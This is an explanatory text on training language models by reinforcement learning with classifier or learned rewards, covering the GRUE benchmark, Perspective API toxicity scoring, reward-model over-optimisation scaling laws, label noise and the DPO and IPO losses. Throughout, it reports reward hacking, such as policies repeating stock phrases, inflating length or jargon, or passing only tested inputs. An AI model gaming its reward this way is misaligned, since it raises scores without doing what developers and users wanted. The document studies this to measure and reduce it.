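The GRUE benchmark reports results on the same kind of task in a table instead of a frontier. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced it together with RL4LMs, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning. In one of GRUE's seven text-generation tasks, the smallest GPT-2 reads up to 64 tokens of a film review and must add 48 tokens that are as positive as possible, even if the review began as a complaint. A DistilBERT classifier trained on IMDb's sentiment labels provides the reward.

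GRUE also measures fluency and variety. Its fluency measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model, here GPT-2, is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. These are averages over five training runs:

| Policy | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Word pairs that occur only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
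| Supervised training on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 51,151 |
| PPO, KL target 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| PPO, KL target 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

PPO without a penalty easily gets the highest sentiment score, but it had learned to write stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt said. The problem is visible in the other two columns, where perplexity rises by almost a third and the number of word pairs that appear only once falls by about a third.

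GRUE's KL targets look far stricter than the 3 to 12 nats in the DPO experiment, apparently because the units differ. GRUE's formulas compute the divergence per token, while Rafailov and colleagues sum it over the whole text. Over 48 tokens, a target of 0.1 per token comes to 4.8 nats.

Perplexity is a weaker check on writing quality than it appears, because a low value only shows that the text is predictable to GPT-2, the model GRUE uses to compute it. Training also started from GPT-2, so perplexity partly measures closeness to the reference model a second time. Supervised training on human-written reviews made perplexity worse, raising it from 32.2 to 35.5.

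The benchmark's settings also make its results hard to compare with the theoretical limit. GRUE samples only from the 50 most likely tokens and forces a minimum length, and both kinds of rule can invalidate a KL penalty. It also discounts rewards, so PPO no longer maximises exactly the penalised reward that the best-policy formula applies to. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Ramamurthy and colleagues call standard, the first of 48 tokens receives only 9% of the credit for the final score, though their list of settings has 0.99, which would make it 62%.

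Small differences between algorithms also need care. Ramamurthy and colleagues propose a variant of PPO, called NLPO, that stops the policy from sampling tokens to which a recent copy of it assigns low probability. At a KL target of 0.1, NLPO scores 0.611 and PPO 0.602. Given the spread between runs, the standard error of that gap is about 0.012, so the difference could easily be chance. In another table in the same paper, from a test of discount factors, NLPO scores 0.637 and PPO 0.605, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Either table alone could give a reader the wrong idea of how secure NLPO's advantage is.

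Unlike the DPO film experiment, GRUE used human raters. On five of the seven tasks, three crowdworkers rated each sampled text for quality and fluency. Their ratings mostly agreed with the automatic metrics as long as the text was natural enough, and on film reviews they also ranked reinforcement learning above supervised training. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect that the exceptions across the tasks were cases of a policy exploiting its metric. The classifier's score therefore seems to track something readers notice, at least while a penalty constrains the policy.

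Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested using different classifiers for the reward and the evaluation. They trained a weaker classifier on about 2,000 labelled reviews for the reward, and scored the policy with the classifier trained on all 20,000. PPO scored 0.598, almost the same as the 0.605 it reached with the full classifier as its reward. Supervised training on 10,000 positive reviews reached only 0.539. This suggests a modest number of labels can be enough for a useful reward. But both classifiers learned from the same kind of data, so they probably share some mistakes.

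### Toxicity tables and the Perspective API

The usual toxicity benchmark takes prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scores continuations with the Perspective API, a free online service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Under the standard protocol, the model writes 25 continuations for each prompt. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. "Toxicity probability" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

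Both numbers depend heavily on how many continuations the model writes. If each continuation has an independent 5% chance of scoring above 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 does is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. With five continuations, as in the HELM benchmark, it is 23%. The same model can therefore have very different toxicity figures in two tables.

Some of the methods in these tables may have been trained on output from the classifier that later scored them. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, mentions DExperts, a widely cited method for steering a model away from toxic text, only as an example of a method trained on Perspective's labels and then scored by Perspective. The training data is worth checking in the DExperts paper itself before relying on the comparison. Training on Perspective's labels would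 pass Perspective's mistakes directly to the method. Human labels from one of Jigsaw's public datasets would be less closely tied to Perspective, but still not independent of it.

The overlap between training and evaluation can begin earlier, when the training data is filtered. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If Perspective wrongly removes harmless text, a later toxicity test that also uses Perspective cannot show what is missing.

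Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. Of the roughly 99,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 counted as toxic in the version published in 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023. The paper reports this as a 49% fall, though its own counts give 46%. The dataset also included 25,000 sentences chosen because they scored in the most toxic quarter of the scale, and only 5,228 of them still scored in that range.

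The average prompt's toxicity score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. This also affects the detoxification exercise, which selects prompts scoring above 0.3. With updated scores, the same rule would probably select a smaller, more toxic set.

Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged outputs of the 37 models in HELM, which had been running for about six months. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of outputs rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models' scores had improved.

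Tables comparing detoxification methods are especially vulnerable to changes in Perspective, because researchers often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers. The paper that introduced UDDIA took its baseline scores this way. When UDDIA was rescored within months of publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The baselines' scores also fell, but by different amounts, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had before. A new method can therefore appear less toxic than older ones only because it was scored with a more lenient version of Perspective.

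Rescoring only the continuations also skews results. Many papers sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic using the published 2020 scores, then score the continuations with the classifier's current version. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than when one version scores both. The old scores leave many milder prompts in the toxic group, which lead to less toxic continuations.

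Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it behaved. But a new policy generates texts that aren't in that archive, so from January 2027 nobody will be able to add comparable results for one to an old table of Perspective scores.

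The replacements also have problems. Detoxify is open and anyone can keep a fixed copy, but its training data come from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service could change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Newer safety classifiers such as Llama Guard accept a written definition of what to flag, so two papers can use the same classifier and measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version and calibrated scores. For a student, the practical minimum is to save the generated texts and record the exact classifier version, so that someone else can grade the texts again.

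### The case for a known reward

A known reward is still a useful research tool, and its most obvious advantage is cost. If a person needed 30 seconds for each of the 150,000 comparisons in the DPO experiment, labelling would take 1,250 hours. At 15 dollars an hour, the minimum that Ramamurthy and colleagues paid their crowdworkers, that would cost almost 19,000 dollars. A classifier can do the same work on one GPU. Every lab that downloads the same fixed copy also gets the same labels, which was not true of Perspective.

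A known reward also gives the researcher a target to check against, and estimating it requires no training. Take one prompt, draw many texts from the reference model and score them. Give each text the weight exp(r/β). The weighted average of the scores estimates the best possible average reward at that β, and the plain average of the weights estimates Z(x). The divergence of the best policy is then

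KL = (best average reward)/β − log Z(x)

In the three-continuation example with β = 1, the best average is 2.46 and Z(x) is 5.42, with a log of 1.69, so the divergence is 2.46 − 1.69 = 0.77 nats, as in the table. The number of samples has to be at least around exp(KL). That is 400 or more texts per prompt at 6 nats, which is easy, but more than 160,000 at 12 nats, which isn't practical. For moderate divergences, a researcher can draw the limit on the graph and see how far below it each algorithm's reward falls.

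Treating a classifier as the true reward makes faults much easier to locate. If PPO performs poorly with the true score as its reward, the fault is in the optimiser or its settings. If it does well with the true score but badly with a learned reward model, the fault is probably in the reward model. When human preferences are used throughout, a bad result could come from the annotators, the reward model, the optimiser or the final judges, and separating these is slow and expensive.

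Treating a classifier as the true reward can be useful for testing machine-written algorithms. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose about 100 loss functions for preference training and tested them on chat. Their favourite, DiscoPOP, blends DPO's loss with an exponential one. They then tested it on film reviews, a task not used in the search, with a sentiment classifier as a proxy for the true reward. At β values from 0.025 to 0.1, DiscoPOP achieved a better combination of reward and divergence than DPO.

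The same test exposed its faults. At β = 0.01 the policy got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. At β = 2.5 and above the loss spiked and the model stopped producing usable output. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the search had used only β = 0.05. They discuss these failures, but their frontier includes only runs that converged, so someone who looked only at the graph would miss them.

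On the frontier, both DPO and the other method drifted further from the reference model and earned less reward at β values of 0.5 and 1, even though a higher β should keep the policy closer under the best-policy formula. This was probably a training problem. On a chat benchmark that reported only a win rate, it could easily have been mistaken for a difference in taste.

More recent work still uses sentiment and toxicity classifiers as targets, sometimes without training the policy. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) steers a model while it generates text. Before each token, the method estimates how likely the finished text is to satisfy a classifier, which the paper calls a verifier, and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. The target distribution is the original model's probability of each text multiplied by the classifier's probability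 that the text has the desired property.

That is the best-policy formula again, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward and β = 1. In the three-continuation example, the resulting policy would produce the enthusiastic text 32% of the time, the lukewarm one 62% and the complaint 6%. This target mostly avoids failures and puts little pressure on the model to be more enthusiastic. Ahmed and colleagues report that their outputs satisfied the constraint with a probability above 95% and lost no quality, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity's limits as a measure of quality apply here too.

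### Questions to ask of a results table

Before comparing rows in such a table, readers should check what supplied the reward, what produced the labels and by what rule, and what graded the result. These can differ between rows, as they do for DPO and PPO-GT.

| Experiment | Reward during training | Preference labels | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on film reviews (Rafailov and colleagues) | None separate from the policy | RoBERTa classifier, higher score always wins | The same RoBERTa classifier |
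| PPO-GT on film reviews (Rafailov and colleagues) | RoBERTa classifier's score | None | The same RoBERTa classifier |
| GRUE film reviews (Ramamurthy and colleagues) | DistilBERT classifier's score | None | The same classifier, GPT-2 perplexity and crowdworkers |
| GRUE with a weaker reward (Ramamurthy and colleagues) | DistilBERT trained on about 2,000 reviews | None | DistilBERT trained on 20,000 reviews |

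When the same classifier provides the reward and grades the results, a higher score is evidence of how well the optimiser raises that score. Only a different grader, ideally a person, can confirm that the text improved. If the grader changes over time, readers also need to know when each row of results was scored. If the researchers released the generated texts, as Pozzobon and colleagues urge, anyone who doubts the grader can rescore the texts with another one and check whether the ranking stays the same.

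## Replacing the given score with a reward model learned from comparisons

A classifier reward gives an exact score for any text the policy writes, but a reward model estimates the score from a limited number of comparisons. Each step in building the reward model adds an error that doesn't occur when the classifier is the reward.

### The steps the exercise skips

The reference model writes several continuations for each prompt. The reward model learns only from these, so texts that the reference model rarely writes are nearly absent from its data. The reference model writes the gushing phrase from the earlier example once in 10,000 continuations, so 5,000 sets of four would contain it about twice. Whether the policy ends up repeating the phrase would depend on a score learned from those two examples.

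Labellers then choose between the continuations. They make mistakes and differ in taste, but they can also share a habit the experimenter didn't want. In a summarisation experiment, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy. The resulting policy mostly copied whole sentences from news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labellers mainly checked for copying because that was a quick check. With more labels of the same kind, the reward model would only have learned this habit more precisely.

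Fitting the reward model adds estimation error. Ziegler and colleagues started from a copy of the language model with a new output layer of random weights. For a choice among four texts, the loss is

loss = −log(exp(r_b) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)])

where r_b is the score of the chosen text. If all four texts score the same, the predicted probability of the choice is 25% and the loss is 1.39. For pairs, guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that 2,000 comparisons brought it down only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones before they did noticeably better than chance.

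The experimenter then checks the reward model on comparisons kept out of its training. This catches a model that has memorised its data, but the held-out pairs usually also come from the reference model, which is the policy before training. Training the policy changes the texts it writes, which is called distribution shift, and the reward model must rank these new texts well. High accuracy on the held-out pairs is only weak evidence that it will.

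The remedy is to sample from the current policy, collect new labels and fit the reward model again. Ziegler and colleagues did this 19 times during a run and collected three-quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point. On summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with the refreshed reward model over one trained with a reward model fitted only once, for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On sentiment, they split evenly between the two.

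Refreshing the reward model changes the target during training, and Ziegler and colleagues sometimes identified a poor labeller only after the model had learned from that person's answers. They recommended collecting labels in separate batches and keeping the reward model frozen between them.

### An Amazon classifier and human labellers

Ziegler and colleagues ran the sentiment task with human annotators and with a classifier in their place, so their paper is one of the few direct tests of what this substitution changes.

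The simulated version used a small classifier, trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and defined its log odds as the true reward. The policy was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuned on fiction from BookCorpus. It was given 32 to 64 tokens of a book and wrote 24 more. In one condition, PPO received the classifier's score for each of 2 million continuations. In the others, the classifier only picked the highest-scoring continuation in each query, and PPO used a reward model fitted to these choices.

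With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, the reward model brought the policy's true reward almost as high as direct access did. The number of queries was 1% to 3% of the number of scores used in the direct condition. The reward model sometimes sped up learning early in training. These results are averages over five runs at a target divergence of 8 nats.

The human version used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 as the policy, with a target of 10 nats. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. A model trained on 5,000 of these choices beat the untrained one on 88% of 1,024 test excerpts, by majority vote of three labellers. A model trained on 20,000 choices did no better than chance against the 5,000-choice model, winning 52% of the time.

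The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that people are four to twelve times as efficient as a classifier at teaching sentiment. The simulated count is the number of labels needed to approach a known maximum, the reward that PPO reached with the exact score. The human count is the number of labels after which adding more stopped improving the win rate. Nobody knows how well a policy with direct access to the labellers' judgement would have done, so both human-trained models could be well below that level.

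The targets also differ in difficulty. To match the Amazon classifier's log odds, a reward model has to reproduce that network's quirks, while a pretrained language model probably already represents something close to "positive and happy". The policies also differed in size and permitted drift. Label noise, however, should have raised the number of human labels needed, because the classifier's labels were consistent while two human labellers agreed on the best of four texts only 38% of the time.

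Ziegler and colleagues compared the human-trained model with one trained on the Amazon classifier's score. Labellers preferred the human-trained model's continuations for 77% of 1,024 excerpts. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the choice of excerpts doesn't explain the result. Differences between training runs might explain some of it, because Ziegler and colleagues call them the largest source of variance but don't estimate them.

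A more likely explanation is the mismatch between product reviews and fiction. A customer's satisfaction with a product differs from the mood of a scene in a novel. Without a KL penalty, the policy produced strings of words such as "easily", "instantly" and "Love this ride", which suit a product review better than a story and hint at what the classifier rewarded. The penalty suppresses such nonsense, but the reward still encourages it.

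The labellers also had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, a rule the classifier lacked. A programming error showed how well the reward model had learned this rule. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

Finally, the same pool of labellers supplied the training data and judged the result. The human-trained policy was trained to produce text that these labellers preferred under these instructions, and Ziegler and colleagues call such an evaluation "perilous". Other labellers, given a differently worded question, might have preferred it less often.

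These explanations all concern what the reward measures, so they don't imply that a learned reward is better because it is learned. Isolating the effect of learning would require a classifier trained on passages of fiction that people had labelled for mood under the same instructions, and a separate group of judges. The 77% figure is still useful to someone running a tutorial because it shows that a rough estimate of the right quality can work better than an exact score for a slightly wrong one.

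### Exact scores against preferences on film reviews

When the goal is the classifier's score itself, the advantage reverses. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses the film-review task to compare methods that differ in how much information about the score they receive. TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, reads the first 60 tokens of an IMDb review and adds up to 60 more. A DistilBERT classifier scores the whole text, and the reward is its "positive" logit, as in Hugging Face's exercise.

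All three methods leave the language model frozen and use another network to adjust its token probabilities during generation. Q# receives the classifier's true scores and learns to predict a text's final score from its beginning. Q#-HF receives only pairs of texts, with the higher-scoring one marked as preferred. It fits a reward model to these pairs and then runs Q# on that model's scores.

PITA also uses only preferences but doesn't train a reward model. It estimates the probability that a continuation will be preferred to the frozen model's default, which is generated by always taking the most likely token. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of being preferred equal the difference in reward. If 80% of the continuations from some point are preferred to the default, PITA treats them as having an advantage of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

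| Method | Information about the reward | Mean sentiment logit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | None | −0.52 | – |
| Q# | True scores | 0.22 | 7.51 |
| Q#-HF | Preferences, through a reward model | −0.44 | 5.22 |
| PITA | Preferences, without a reward model | 0.01 | 7.27 |

PITA achieved 72% of the gain that Q# made with the true scores, while Q#-HF achieved 11%. Q#-HF also stayed closer to the frozen model, but this explains little of the gap. If gains grow with the square root of the divergence, Q# would still have gained about 0.62 at Q#-HF's divergence of 5.22 nats, compared with 0.08 for Q#-HF.

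The preferences clearly contained useful information, because PITA used the same kind of labels. The problem was the fitted reward model, which Bobbili and colleagues say seems to have learned poorly. This fits Ziegler and colleagues' result, where a reward model with enough queries came close to the true score. Q#-HF's 11% is therefore better read as an example of a badly fitted reward model than as the usual result of learning one. The table also gives only one figure per method, without the spread between training runs, and PITA's developers built the Q#-HF baseline themselves.

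### Why the true score rises and then falls

A reward model's errors matter more as training goes on, because the policy moves towards whatever the model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with only three possible texts. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as length.

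Suppose the spurious feature is 0.1 for the first two texts and 1 for the third (values chosen here for illustration). The rewards are then 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64, so the worst text has the highest reward. The formula for the best policy gives:

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
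| Best policy, β = 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Best policy, β = 0.01 | 3.51 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts probability from the mediocre text to the good text, and quality improves. With a weaker penalty, it shifts probability to the rare bad text, and the reward keeps rising. This over-optimisation happens without any change to the reward model.

To measure the effect in real language models, Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of thousands of texts. Human judges would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, originally trained for InstructGPT, instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of texts, labelling the higher-scoring text in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy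 and also recorded its gold score.

They used PPO and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. With both, the gold score rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

where the policy starts at 0, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. (The paper calls them α and β, but β already stands for the KL penalty here.) Roughly, a is the rate of early improvement and b is the strength of the later damage. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

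The PPO curve peaks where its slope, a − b·log d − b, is zero, which is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.24, again chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.08 when d = 4.48, or about 20 nats. The score falls to 0.93 at 49 nats and 0.47 at 100 nats, and at about 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started.

Results for individual questions can differ considerably from the averages. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 answers, it picked one about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for a person, and the experiment measures only the damage from the proxy's errors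 in imitating the gold model.

Random error in the proxy's scores explains part of the gap between proxy and gold. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A text that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then scores only 1 point above average on gold, on average. But the average gold score still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall.

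Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in that data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The paper proposes adapting the reward model to the policy's internal representations as they change.

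A KL penalty helped less than one might expect. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, it stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not give a higher gold score at the same divergence. They warn that this could depend on their settings. A new reward model can do more, because it resets the errors. If training consists of k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, their formula becomes

gold score = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

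If a and b keep the same values in every round and the distances add up, four rounds would raise the score at 20 nats from 1.08 to about 2.56. The formula must fail at some point as the rounds get shorter. This calculation is a reason to expect refreshing to help, but the size of the gain is speculative.

### What later experiments add

Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score a proxy can reach grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons adds slightly less than the one before.

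The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which fit the smallest proxy almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), but returns diminish quickly under both.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit for a simplified setting in which every text's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The gain can't exceed

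σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the divergence in nats, and p is the share of all texts that could answer a given prompt. Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, moving beyond 9.2 nats cannot raise this limit with 5,000 comparisons. With 60,000 it is 11.7 nats, so twelve times the labels support only 2.5 more nats of drift. A real reward model generalises between similar texts, which this model leaves out, so these figures are no guide to setting β. They do show why the permitted drift should depend on the amount of data. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

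Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), performance under such methods can start to decline before the first pass through the training data ends.

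Overoptimization also appears with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2% on a different medical benchmark, at around step 240. By step 600, that score had dropped to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%.

Accuracy doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model from early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

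At step 45, the logged divergence in that run was still below 0.01. Programs log divergence in different units, but even when it is measured in nats, no fixed value marks where over-optimisation begins. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, in training without a penalty tied to a reference model, similar divergences accompanied severe over-optimisation in a model of 2.8 billion parameters but not in a smaller or a larger one. The only reliable way to find where quality peaks is to measure it separately during training.

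### Why one classifier cannot reveal the fall

The usual tutorial lacks that separate measurement because one classifier is both the proxy and the gold model. Of the columns in the three-text table above, such a run would produce only the average reward, which rises from 0.49 to 0.64.

For any reward, the best-policy formula implies that the average reward rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the policy. A variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the average. If the classifier's score falls during a run, the cause is the optimiser, its settings or chance, not over-optimisation of that score.

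Some proxies differ from the true reward but cannot cause it to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always wrong by the same constant. This proxy ranks every text correctly, so using it to pick the best of more and more samples cannot systematically lower the true reward. Errors do harm only when they change the ranking among the texts that training favours.

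A student can see the fall by using the sentiment classifier as the gold model. The classifier labels pairs of continuations, a small reward model learns from the labels, and PPO trains on the reward model's score while the program also records the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues' simulated experiment used this design, but with 20,000 or more queries and a target of 8 nats, the learned reward worked well. A few thousand comparisons and a much weaker penalty should be more likely to produce a fall. The labels are free, so the experiment adds little work beyond a second training run.

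Such an exercise teaches how a learned reward fails, but the classifier still defines success, so its own mistakes about people stay hidden.

### Classifier rewards and automatic checks

The programs that check answers in maths and code training are, like a classifier reward, given from the start rather than learned from comparisons.

If the goal is the right answer to a sum, comparing the final number with the known answer tests exactly that. A sentiment classifier, by contrast, is a learned model. Even though it is fixed, the policy can move to texts unlike any in the classifier's training data. Distribution shift therefore affects a classifier reward too, but the usual tutorial includes no way to detect it.

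Bobbili and colleagues tested an exact answer check and a learned reward model as rewards on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model alone solved 69.1% of the problems. It solved 78.4% with Q#, which used the exact check, and 67.2% with Q#-HF, which used the learned reward model. With PITA, which learned from preferences, it solved 77.1%.

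On 1,319 test problems, that last drop is small enough to be chance. But when each model answers every problem eight times and its most common answer counts, the untrained model scores 85.8% and Q#-HF scores 78.1%, a gap of about five standard errors. So the learned reward lowered accuracy on a task where the exact check helped.

The labels may be part of the reason. They always ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, but when both answers were correct or both were wrong, another maths model chose between them. The reward model therefore had to learn to predict that model's choices as well as correctness.

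An exact check also limits what the policy can gain, whereas a classifier's log odds have no upper limit. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best-policy formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the reward does not favour one correct answer over another. At β = 1, a model that is right 69% of the time would become right 86% of the time.

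The contrast weakens when the check covers only part of the goal. In one GSM8K problem about the cost of party bags, the answer is 24 dollars. A solution that adds 16 and 8 for no reason gets the same reward as a sound one, which matters if the goal is a model that explains its work. Similarly, a program can pass its tests by handling only the inputs used in them. In both cases, as with a classifier, training can raise the reward without improving what the developer wanted.

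The distinction between a sentiment classifier and an answer key also weakens when an experimenter only wants to know which algorithm raises a given score most efficiently, because the classifier then tests that goal as exactly as an answer key would. The difference matters once someone describes the result as better reviews or safer text.

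## Adding label noise to the comparisons

An experimenter who replaces annotators with a classifier must choose a rule for turning two scores into one label. The film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues used deterministic labels, which always favored the text with the higher score. People are less consistent, and their inconsistency changes both what a model can learn from the labels and how many labels it needs.

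### Three labelling rules

A program can add label noise by drawing the winner at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, or by picking the higher-scoring text and then flipping a fixed share of the labels at random. For two texts with log odds of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring text wins 73% of the time under a Bradley–Terry draw and 80% with 20% flips, compared with 100% under deterministic labels.

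| Scores of the two texts | Higher score always wins | Bradley–Terry draw | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 100% | 73% | 80% |
| 3.00 and 2.99 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 and −2 | 100% | 99% | 80% |

Flipping puts as many errors on obvious pairs as on near ties. A Bradley–Terry draw puts most of them on near ties.

The Bradley–Terry draw also depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores are probabilities, no gap can exceed 1, so even a rave review beats a scathing one at most 73% of the time. An experimenter can correct this by multiplying the gap by a constant before drawing. The other two rules use only the order of the scores, so log odds and probabilities give the same labels.

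### Why noise-free labels are a different problem

Deterministic labels make the ranking easier to learn, but they contain no information about how far apart the scores are. Texts scoring 3, 1 and −2 produce the same labels as texts scoring 3, 2.99 and −50. In Bradley–Terry data, the lower-scoring text is preferred in 12% of comparisons when the gap is 2 and 0.7% when the gap is 5, so the gap can be estimated from the labels.

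With deterministic labels, no finite scores minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose a reward model already gives the three continuations from the earlier example their true log odds of 3, 1 and −2. Its average loss over the three possible pairs is 0.061. Doubling every score lowers the loss to 0.007, tripling them lowers it to 0.0009, and it keeps falling towards zero as the scores grow. If the labels were instead drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, then with enough data the true scores would give the lowest loss, because larger scores would assign too little probability to the comparisons that the lower-scoring continuation wins.

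Doubling every reward gap has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. In DPO, the policy's own log-ratios take the place of the reward, so when preferences are certain, the loss is lowest at an infinite log-ratio and the losing text's probability goes to zero whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this argument against both DPO and standard RLHF in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showing that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty.

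Their argument also applies to noisy data when each pair has few labels. If people prefer one text 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three comparisons will all favour it, and a single comparison always gives an observed preference rate of 0% or 100%. Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair.

### IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the log-ratio a finite target. For one comparison, in the notation used here, it is

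loss = (log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the winner's log-ratio should exceed the loser's by 5 nats, and at β = 1 by 0.5. Going beyond the target raises the loss again. Suppose only two texts exist and the reference model writes each half of the time. The probability that the trained policy writes the preferred text is then:

| Share of comparisons it wins | β | DPO | IPO |
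|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 100% | 56% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 80% | 2 | 67% | 54% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 57% |
| 80% | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95% |

DPO responds to β once the labels contain upsets, and IPO responds in both cases.

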